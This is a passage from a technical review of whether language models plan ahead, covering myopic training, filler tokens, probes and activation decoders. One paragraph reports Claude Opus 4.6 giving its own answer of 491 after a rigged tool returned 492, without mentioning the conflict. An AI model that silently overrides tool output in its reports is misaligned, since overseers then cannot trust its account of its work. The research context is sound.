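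However, a model can hold information about later tokens without being trained to predict extra tokens. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, models trained with either loss held a good deal of this information on two path-finding tasks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that predicting extra tokens failed on some versions of the star graph task, while training a model to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all of them.

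Results on ordinary language are less clear than those on puzzles. Developers have used multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, and *AdaMTP* (2026) cites better use of data and longer-range planning as the reasons. But when *KORMo* (2025), a project to build an open Korean model, compared it with next-token prediction in models of about a billion parameters, multi-token prediction scored slightly lower on average. Those models were trained on 60 billion tokens, far fewer than large models use.

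The extra predictions may also interfere with the main one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) splits their gradient into two parts. One trains each extra head to match the prediction the model will make when it reaches that token, and the other comes from the difference between that prediction and the actual text. The second part is noisy and disrupts next-token learning, especially in larger models, so the paper proposes removing it. *LightMTP* (2026) instead trains a model to predict its own future activations. This made the activations more informative about later tokens and harmed next-token prediction less than the usual extra heads do.

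### Rewarding whole texts

Reinforcement learning directly trains a model to choose words for their consequences. The model writes a complete answer, and a program scores it. In the basic method, called policy gradient, the score multiplies the training signal for every token in the answer. If a couplet gets a high score for rhyming, training makes all of its words more likely, including those before the rhyme. An early word can therefore become more common because it helps the model reach a good ending, even if people rarely write it there. The method is crude because words that didn't affect the rhyme get the same score.

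The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on which answers the model tries. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small transformer trained to find paths through a graph. Ordinary training on example paths taught the model how often each node had followed another on the way to a given target. The paper proved that policy gradient, with a reward of one for a correct path and zero otherwise, has the same loss as ordinary training on the correct paths that the model generates itself. The advantage of policy gradient came from finding correct paths missing from the original examples. However, it also led the model to produce fewer and fewer different paths, even after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems.

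Reinforcement learning cannot reward a correct answer that the model never produces. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on star graphs with 25 paths before any reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts per problem, choosing the first step at random would find the right path about 48% of the time, but the model solved none of 50 problems because it consistently preferred wrong paths. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that success depends on the original model already giving the desired behaviour enough probability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or mainly strengthens existing ones. A model that plans more after reinforcement learning may have learned to plan during its original next-token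 training.

Reinforcement learning may also improve written plans instead of internal ones, since it usually lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning in their experiments for this reason. Even with ordinary training, writing out the steps made their task far easier. Models taught to write the path backwards from the goal before answering learned to solve graphs 20 steps deep within 20 training updates.

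## Do models store information they do not yet need?

Next-token training can push a model to prepare for later predictions. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether models do this by comparing ordinary models with myopic ones, whose training stops later losses from changing earlier computations.

### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task in which they knew what a model ought to prepare. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is on, the correct output depends on the ten previous numbers:

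yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number never appears in the current answer. It matters only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

A two-layer transformer could solve the task in two ways. It could compute the sine of each number in the first layer as the number arrives, then collect and add the ten stored sines in the second layer. Or it could store nothing, collect the ten raw numbers in the second layer and compute all ten sines there at once. This brute-force method requires a single layer to compute a complicated function of ten numbers, so it should do much worse in a model of the same size.

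Linear probes showed that the ordinary models computed the sines in advance. After the first layer, a probe could read the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it could read the earlier ones too. The probe could not have computed the sines itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

At p = 0.01, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.10. A model that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26. These losses are divided by p because only that fraction of positions requires the sum. At any position, there is a 90% chance that the switch stays off for the next ten positions. The ordinary model therefore learned to compute sines even though it would never use about nine in ten of them.

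This shows that a transformer can learn to store information for later when a task requires it. Ordinary text may not require it, if the features that help the model predict the next token are also the ones it needs for later tokens (the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis).

### GPT-2 and Pythia

On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 64-token extracts from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset:

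| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average (geometric mean) than the myopic one did. Access to earlier positions gave the ordinary model a benefit of 2.05 and the myopic one 1.93, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit.

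The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on. Pre-caching would produce this pattern, because preparation makes early predictions worse and helps only later ones.

The locally myopic model's advantage of 0.02 estimates the local myopia bonus, which is the present accuracy that the ordinary model gives up to prepare for later. Because this estimate is small, GPT-2 is less likely to be doing heavy pre-caching that the myopia gap misses. The true bonus may be higher, since training may not find the best possible weights.

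A newer experiment with a different design gives a similar figure. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, inserted an extra position after every token. The token's own position stored information for later, while the extra position made the prediction and was readable only for a short time. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion.

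Most of that improvement at the larger size came from the extra computation. A control model that had the same extra positions, but used them for both predicting and storing, also beat the standard model. Separating the two jobs improved the result by only a further 0.019 to 0.021 at each of the five sizes. Storing and predicting seem to compete, but in these models the effect was small and did not grow with size.

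Wu and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of open models, at eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They concluded that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

However, the dataset of 10 million short sequences was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so both the ordinary and the myopic runs began from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. The myopic models therefore inherited any pre-caching those checkpoints had learned, and may have lost only part of it. Their results show how much worse a model becomes when the pressure to prepare is removed, not the loss that the best myopic model would reach. The larger gap could mean that larger models prepare more, or that the change in training disrupts them more.

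### Multiplication

Arithmetic gives a model more to compute in advance than most prose does. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written with the last digit first and padded with zeros to equal length. When a four-digit number was multiplied by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the entire product right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. With the eight-digit number first, the gap was much smaller, at 51% to 41%. The advantage of preparation appeared only on problems of intermediate difficulty, since both models were almost perfect when either number had three digits or fewer, and both failed on two eight-digit numbers.

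The numbers were written with the last digit first, so the added zeros came after the digits that matter. Predicting another zero takes no arithmetic, so a model could use those positions to start on the multiplication. Wu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, padding numbers of up to five digits to either five or ten digits. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the longer padding raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 99% but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The myopic model's training did not reward it for computing anything at the zeros, and the researchers suggest that the longer input also made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

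### Working during filler tokens

The zeros are an example of filler tokens, which contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions at which to compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list of short digit strings added up to zero, ignoring carries. On lists of 12 items, its accuracy was close to chance (66%) when it had to answer immediately and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

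The model learned to use the dots when half the training examples instead wrote out the sum of every pair, a method in which each step can be done independently. When every example contained only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. Examples that wrote out steps depending on earlier results did not help either. The loss on the final answer rewarded preparing during the dots, but that was not enough for the model to learn how. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with filler than without it.

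Some later models gain from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer maths problems with no written reasoning. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. But on generated arithmetic, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

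Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model computes anything at the filler positions, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of other tokens and the pattern of attention (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reading Between the Dots*, which examines the activations of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The logit lens often revealed the retrieved fact at the filler positions.

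They then tested whether the answer depended on what those positions held. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what attention reads at the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question. The model gave that answer outright 13% of the time, so the dots carried usable information but were not its only source.

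The location of the information also mattered for sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

This is a very clear case of implicit planning, because the dots are the same whatever number the model stores. The researchers usually supplied the dots, but a related model, Kimi K2.5, could also write them itself. On a task with linked equations, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots before answering.

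It is less clear why training produced this ability. Either pre-caching or circuit sharing could explain it, since a model uses the same weights at every dot as it does to answer a question. On the linked equations, Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek's activations over the dots resembled its usual computation at the answer position, but spread over more positions. That would fit circuit sharing, though their experiments did not test where the ability came from.

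### Features with no immediate use

Rofin and colleagues studied how individual features develop during training, using tasks where they could tell which features helped predict the next token. In one task, Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens and continues with ten copies of the most common one. If there is a tie, the later tokens can be any of the tied ones. Tracking the most common token does not help predict the random tokens, but it is needed to predict the tokens that follow.

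The researchers trained models with and without pre-caching, and with and without circuit sharing. During the random part, probes were worst at reading the most common token from models that had neither. Allowing either one improved the probes' performance, so circuit sharing helped even without pre-caching.

In a harder version, Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half. In the natural solution, the first layer marks each position just after an "A", and the second layer looks up the marked positions. Circuit sharing did not replace this marking step. Ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, while myopic models got it right 76% of the time with or without circuit sharing. In the simpler task, which needs no marking, myopic models scored between 96% and 100%.

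The board game Othello provides a less artificial example. Players take turns placing pieces, which can change the colour of pieces already on the board. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to predict legal next moves in random games, written as lists of moves. At any point in a game, the colour of some pieces affects which moves are legal now, while the colour of others makes no difference yet. Probes could read both kinds of piece from the model's activations, but they were more accurate for the pieces that mattered immediately, and the difference increased in deeper layers.

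To trace where these features came from, the researchers trained the model twice, identically. The first run gave them the finished features, and during the second they measured how much each part of the gradient moved the model towards those features. For pieces with no immediate effect, the direct part of the gradient made no clear contribution (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74). The pre-cached part contributed between 0.55 and 3.05, and the shared part between 2.93 and 9.91. Circuit sharing seems to have done more than pre-caching to make the model store information about these pieces. The result comes from a single training run and covers only the 16 central squares.

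The natural-language experiments used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Small four-layer models reached an average loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, yet probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both. These features help predict the next word, so a model can learn them without any training signal from later losses.

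Pre-caching had more influence on a feature that tracked how far through the story a token was. In the two middle layers, it contributed more than direct learning did. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer a token's place in the story from the text. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching but syntax does not. But their evidence for coherence is the lower loss, and they did not compare the coherence of stories that the two kinds of model wrote.

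### Why is one myopia gap six times the other?

The gap on TinyStories is 0.76, compared with 0.12 for GPT-2. This is puzzling because the TinyStories model is much smaller, and in the Pythia experiments it was the larger models that had larger gaps. Several differences between the studies could explain it:

| | Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 | Rofin and colleagues, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
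| Length of activation vector | 768 | 128 |
| Tokens processed in training | About 290 million | About 66 million |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Later losses train the key and value weights | Yes | No |

The last row may matter most. Wu and colleagues count the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values as part of the later position's computation, so their myopic model can learn how to search the earlier activations and what to take from them. It cannot change an earlier activation to help a later prediction.

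Rofin and colleagues block the gradient one step later, after the model has computed the keys and values. A later loss then cannot train the weights that produce keys and values for earlier positions, so those weights learn only from cases in which a position attends to itself. Their myopic model therefore has no incentive to pre-cache and less opportunity to learn how to use breadcrumbs, and both could raise its loss. If so, 0.76 overstates the value of pre-caching by Wu and colleagues' standard.

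Training length may also contribute. The myopia gap is the difference between the best possible models, but the TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps. Some of the measured difference might come from the myopic model learning more slowly, and might shrink with more training. The myopic GPT-2 had about 9,000 steps to catch up.

The text could matter as well. Children's stories often repeat names and phrases, and transformers often continue a repeated phrase using a mechanism that resembles the solution to Conditioned Majority. One layer records which token came before each position, and a later layer uses that record to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Myopic training makes such two-step mechanisms hard to learn. The two gaps therefore can't be compared as if only the text differed. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers could train one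 architecture on both datasets, with both ways of blocking the gradient, until the losses stop falling.

### Comparing a feature's present and later effects

Repeating the training of a large model to trace its features would be very expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs only the finished model. They set a feature w to zero at one position and measure how much each subsequent prediction changes, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The measure is a ratio:

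Q(w) = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction

Q is the total effect of removing a feature on later predictions, divided by the effect on the next prediction. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.30 in total, Q is 15. Under certain approximations, Q equals the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence on the feature near the end of training. It does not describe influences earlier in training, and it leaves out circuit sharing.

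The researchers calculated Q for 14,565 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature, they chose texts in which it was especially active, removed it where it was strongest, and followed the effects over a ten-token window. They averaged the ratios across the texts.

Features with very high Q mostly concerned code. The highest score, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions. Others in the top ten responded to function calls, software licences, and colons or other punctuation. Adding high-Q features to the activations while the model generated text made it produce more code and punctuation. Rofin and colleagues suggest that code requires more pre-caching because a model has to keep track of the code's formal structure. An opening bracket, for instance, affects what must come many tokens later.

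But features for code and formal structure were common among the lowest scores too. A feature for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had the lowest, 0.002. Such features may appear at both extremes partly because Q is a ratio. Code often leaves little doubt about the next token, so removing a feature may hardly change that prediction. Dividing by a number close to zero then gives an enormous Q even if the later effects are modest. If the later tokens are the predictable ones, Q will be close to zero instead. The researchers excluded features with very little total effect, but a feature's effect on either the next token or later ones can still be tiny. A feature with a high Q therefore has its effects mainly on later tokens, but those effects may be small.

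### Predicting later words and preparing for them

Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps relied on. Features with higher Q tended to match less closely at every distance. Features that helped to predict upcoming tokens tended to have most of their effect on the next token.

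They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that the ability to predict later tokens does not come from "implicit planning". This is a reasonable reading for typical features over short distances, since a feature for the topic of a text can help predict both the next word and several later ones.

But stored information can help a model make a later prediction without revealing the predicted token. In the sine task, a stored sine is only one of ten terms in a future answer. In Conditioned Majority, the mark on a position shows only where to look later. A map trained to predict upcoming tokens could easily miss these intermediate results, even though they are the clearest known cases of pre-caching.

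The correlation is also weak evidence about rare constraints such as rhyme. At the end of a line of verse, a model might represent "rabbit" as the last word of the next line. Even if Gemma had a few dozen features like this, they would barely affect an average over more than 14,000 features. The maps were trained on general text, where a direction that matters only at line breaks in poetry would be of little use. The rhyme would also usually come more than five tokens later, and in a long line it could fall outside the ten-token window used for Q.

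A low Q does not rule out explicit planning either. If removing "rabbit" changes the later predictions by 0.5 in total and the next one by 0.01, Q is 50. If the planned word also strongly influences how the line begins, the next prediction might change by 0.5 instead, and Q would be only 1, even though the effect on later words is the same. Q could be even lower over the very short distance between an article and its noun. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" may affect the article more than the noun, since the article itself then helps the model predict the noun.

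## How much of the coming text can be read from activations?

Experiments with myopic training and filler tokens show that models can prepare results in advance, but they don't measure how much of a coming sentence or answer is present in the activations at a given moment. Researchers have tried to measure this by decoding later text from earlier activations. They have recovered good guesses at the next few tokens, the subject of the next paragraph and some broad properties of whole answers, but few of the details.

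### A few tokens ahead

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next two tokens are "New" and "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether "York" can already be predicted from the activation at "in". They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and tried to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one.

"Future Lens" tests how well a single GPT-J activation predicts later tokens. One method trains linear maps to predict a later token from the activation alone. Another copies the activation into a separate run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, to see whether the model produces the original continuation, such as "New York City". The second method worked much better when the unrelated prompt was replaced with ten vectors trained to bring out the later token. With activations from the middle layers, this trained prompt recovered GPT-J's choice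 for the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear maps and 20% for a table of which token most often follows which.

The 48% doesn't reflect the activation alone, because the separate run also received the actual next token, and "York" is fairly easy to guess after "New". The activation clearly helped, but it may have supplied information about the general topic rather than the word "York". The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident in its next token, and 26% where it was less than 30% confident.

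Multi-token names were no easier to predict than other text, so the result doesn't depend on phrases like "New York City". But it could occur without the model preparing for later tokens. For example, a model that has identified the place needs that information to predict "New", and the same information also helps predict "York", so Wu and colleagues would call it a breadcrumb.

### The next paragraph

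*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about whole upcoming paragraphs. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write articles and recorded its activations at the blank line before each new paragraph. They pasted these activations into a copy of the model whose prompt was otherwise empty, and let it write. They also trained a linear map from the activations to a list of 1,024 numbers that represents a passage of text and that an existing decoder can turn back into words.

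For comparison, they gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph and had it write the rest. The scores below are average cosine similarities between numerical representations of each text and the original paragraph, so 1 would be a perfect match:

| How the text was produced | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations pasted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
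| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Everything written so far | 0.82 |

The activations revealed about as much about the coming text as its first five tokens would, but this does not mean that the model had already chosen those tokens. An opening such as "The Mayan pyramids at Tikal" indicates a paragraph's subject but little of its content, and the decoded texts also matched the subject more often than the details. GPT-4o-mini judged that 76% of the texts from the linear map had at least a related subject, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. For texts from the pasted activations, the figures were 43% and 15%.

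Much of the information about the subject could come from the earlier text. An article about the Maya will probably continue with another paragraph about the Maya, and the empty prompt had no access to the earlier text. A second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B, reduces this problem by changing the subject between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Over 20 pairs of subjects, texts decoded from positions before the blank line had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it.

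Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph just in time. This makes sense if the prompt names both subjects, since the model can use attention to look up the second subject when needed. But the method may miss information that is present earlier. Activations pasted from the middle of a sentence are likely to make the model finish that sentence, even if they also contain information about the next paragraph.

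The researchers also tested which layers most influenced the subject of the decoded text. Their prompt asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They took the activations at the blank line from both versions and combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other. Layers 25 to 35, out of 42, had the most influence.

### The whole answer

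Predicting a whole text was harder. Pochinkov and colleagues trained another linear map to predict an outline of the article from the activations at the end of the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the article's subject at least moderately well, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it. The match in subject is weak evidence, because the prompts already gave a title and the topics to cover.

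Dong and colleagues trained small probes on the activations of prompts to predict properties of the answer rather than its wording. These properties were the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and their base versions.

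The probes beat random guessing on every classification task. Their predictions of answer length and the number of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the actual values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on datasets they weren't trained on. They predicted answer length far better than the models themselves, which gave poor estimates when asked.

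A probe can easily beat chance on some of these properties. A request to explain photosynthesis usually gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of Peru, so a probe could predict length from the kind of question. A probe that can tell hard medical questions from easy ones will often predict whether the answer is correct. In both cases, the activations may encode only properties of the prompt and no plan for the answer.

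Accuracy also changed as the model wrote. For the animal in the story and the correctness of the answer, it was high at the start, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model begins with an overall plan and then concentrates on local choices. The late rise is less surprising, since by then both are easier to infer from the text already written.

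### Recalled templates

A model might also prepare an answer by recalling a template, such as the usual order of a cover letter. To show this, researchers would have to find information about later parts of the letter in the model's activations before it writes them, and show that the model then uses that information. Letters that all follow the same order are not enough evidence, because the model could work out each part from the one before.

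The clearest evidence of templates is in models' outputs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. They collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that the wording of both kinds of model was about equally varied overall. In the tuned model, the most common sequence of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of the responses on average, almost twice the share in the base model. About a quarter of the tuned model's responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

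The researchers then lined up the responses with a program for comparing biological sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that recurred word for word at the same place in at least a fifth of the responses. When they asked a tuned model about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its responses contained the same spans in the same order, with varied wording in between. The base models' responses had no such shared sequence of spans.

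Li and colleagues call this an implicit blueprint. They suggest that a tuned model writes coherent long answers by working toward passages from which it can reliably predict its own continuation. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this, and a model that chose its earlier words in order to reach an anchor span would be planning explicitly. But the recurring spans cannot show that a model plans this way, because they would also appear if each span just made the next one very likely.

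Li and colleagues applied the linear probe from *Future Lens* to the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and found that upcoming tokens were easier to predict from the tuned model's activations. They attribute this to the tuned model writing more predictable text. A comparison across models supports this explanation, since the base model's activations predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's text. A probe's success therefore partly reflects how predictable the text is, even to a model that did not write it.

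The results on length and reasoning steps are also consistent with the model recalling a template. Both properties describe the form of an answer, and both were easier to predict in chat models, whose tuning may have made their formats more regular. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the form before the answer begins, but these experiments did not test whether the model uses it. A direct test would replace the activations at the end of a request for a numbered list with those from a request for a letter, then check whether the later parts of the answer change as well as the opening.

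### Information shared with later choices

A trained probe can learn patterns of its own, so *Internal Planning in Language Models* uses a method that does not train anything to predict the later text. It estimates mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = the sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If A and B are independent, the mutual information is zero. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they always match, it is one bit.

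Activations contain too many numbers to count directly how often two of them occur together, so the researchers trained an autoencoder to compress a whole block of activations into a single code from a fixed list, and to rebuild the activations from that code. A is the code for everything the model computed on the text so far, except in the last layer. B is the code for the last-layer activation that determines a particular later token. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and put these frequencies into the formula.

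They then divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the figures show how the shared information changes with distance, but not how much a model plans in absolute terms.

For small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but for models trained to find a path through a graph, it stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, the initial activations shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with that of the first. This would make sense if the model worked back from the goal, although the researchers also suggest that the second node may simply be less uncertain.

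Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For the problems that a model solved, the researchers measured how much information its initial activations shared with the correct path it did not write, and divided this by the figure for the decoy:

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 1.45 | 60% |
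| Several tokens | 6.29 | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above one, so the activations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The researchers take this as a sign that the model keeps alternatives available. However, the model may not have compared the two paths before choosing. A search backwards from the goal could reach both and so leave information about the unused one in the activations.

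### Turning activations into sentences

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model was playing Taboo, where it had to help the user guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word. An oracle's usual training includes a task like the one in *Future Lens*, in which it receives activations from a stretch of web text and predicts the tokens before or after that stretch.

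An oracle's correct answer about the coming text is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from a model's activations and answers from that text alone. An oracle that can recover the first line of a couplet might find a rhyme for it without using the model's plan. Web text adds another difficulty because a person wrote the continuation, which may differ from what the model would have written. The paper recommends training on the model's own text and using activations from several layers and positions.

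A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it does not need questions with known answers. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

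One of their examples is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". To test whether this information affected the ending, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time and, when strong enough, made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings.

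This goes further than a successful probe because it shows that changing the activation at the line break can change the ending. But the edit changed the carrot as well as the rabbit. A poem about cheese may well lead to a mouse even if the model has not chosen an ending in advance, so the experiment does not show whether the edit changed a planned word or only the poem's subject.

An arithmetic example gives clearer evidence of storage. The researchers told Opus to use a code tool for a problem whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A feature circuit supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The final answer drew more strongly on this stored result than on the tool's output.

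The descriptions also contain many false claims about the input and are more reliable on general themes than on specific details. This matters for finding plans because a planned word is a specific detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. In their autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chen slowed this increase by training on the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one.

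A description can also miss information that the activations contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an autoencoder on models trained to keep a secret word. The autoencoder was trained on activations from layer 24, but for six of the words it revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer. Failing to find a planned word at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't planned one.

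### Why a readable future may not be a plan

These researchers disagree about whether a successful reading shows planning. Dong and colleagues count any prediction clearly better than chance as response planning. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at the paragraph scale if information about a paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. Pal and colleagues do not call their result planning.

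Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model isn't necessarily planning just because its future output can be read from its activations. Their example is a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has a predictable future but doesn't plan. Mutual information has the same problem. If the model counted up in twos from a random starting number, its first activations would share a lot of information with every later choice, because the starting number determines them all. *Internal Planning in Language Models* therefore does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

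Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information that such probes find, by repeating the experiment on animals in stories. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Scores for the Qwen-3 models varied, and the best were close to 0.6.

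They then replaced the activations at that last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model relied on the information there, it should have switched to the other animal. Every model they tested switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

This is good evidence that the information at the last token does not usually determine the choice. It is weaker evidence that the model stores nothing useful in advance, because the replacement left the rest of the prompt unchanged. At later positions, the model could still attend to the original first sentence and anything it had computed there. If a story about polishing a car leads the model to write about a fox, the model could use that sentence to choose the fox again.

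Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the model chooses earlier words to fit the animal it will name. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. Even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, these words would not be evidence of explicit planning.

Parts of this objection appear in the original studies. Dong and colleagues left to later work the question of whether the information influences what the model writes. Pochinkov and colleagues warned that a complex probe might infer a plan that the model does not have. Pasting activations into an empty prompt avoids training a probe but has a similar problem. If the activations reveal what the earlier text was about, the copy of the model that receives them can work out a likely next paragraph from that.

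## Does a planned noun change the small words before it?

Finding an upcoming animal or rhyme in a model's activations doesn't show that it affects the words leading up to it. Grammatical agreement makes this effect easier to test, because the earlier word has only two or three possible forms and the later word determines which is correct. If a model's representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" instead of "a", the model is planning backward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. This would also count as explicit planning in the sense of Pochinkov's post, even though the model never writes the plan out.

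*We Found an Neuron in GPT-2* (2023) was an early study of how a model chooses between "a" and "an". The researchers gave GPT-2 Large a prompt in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree. The prompt ended just after the second "picked", and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the researchers changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, the model preferred "a". They then reran the lemon prompt with one neuron's activation copied from the apple prompt, which restored half of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". This neuron raises the logit of "an" directly, so it acts in the last step of the computation. The post does not explain how the model gets from "apple" to that step.

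GPT-2 Large also predicted "an" too rarely. In about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The researchers suggested that smaller models fall back on "a" because it is more common.

### Three agreement tasks

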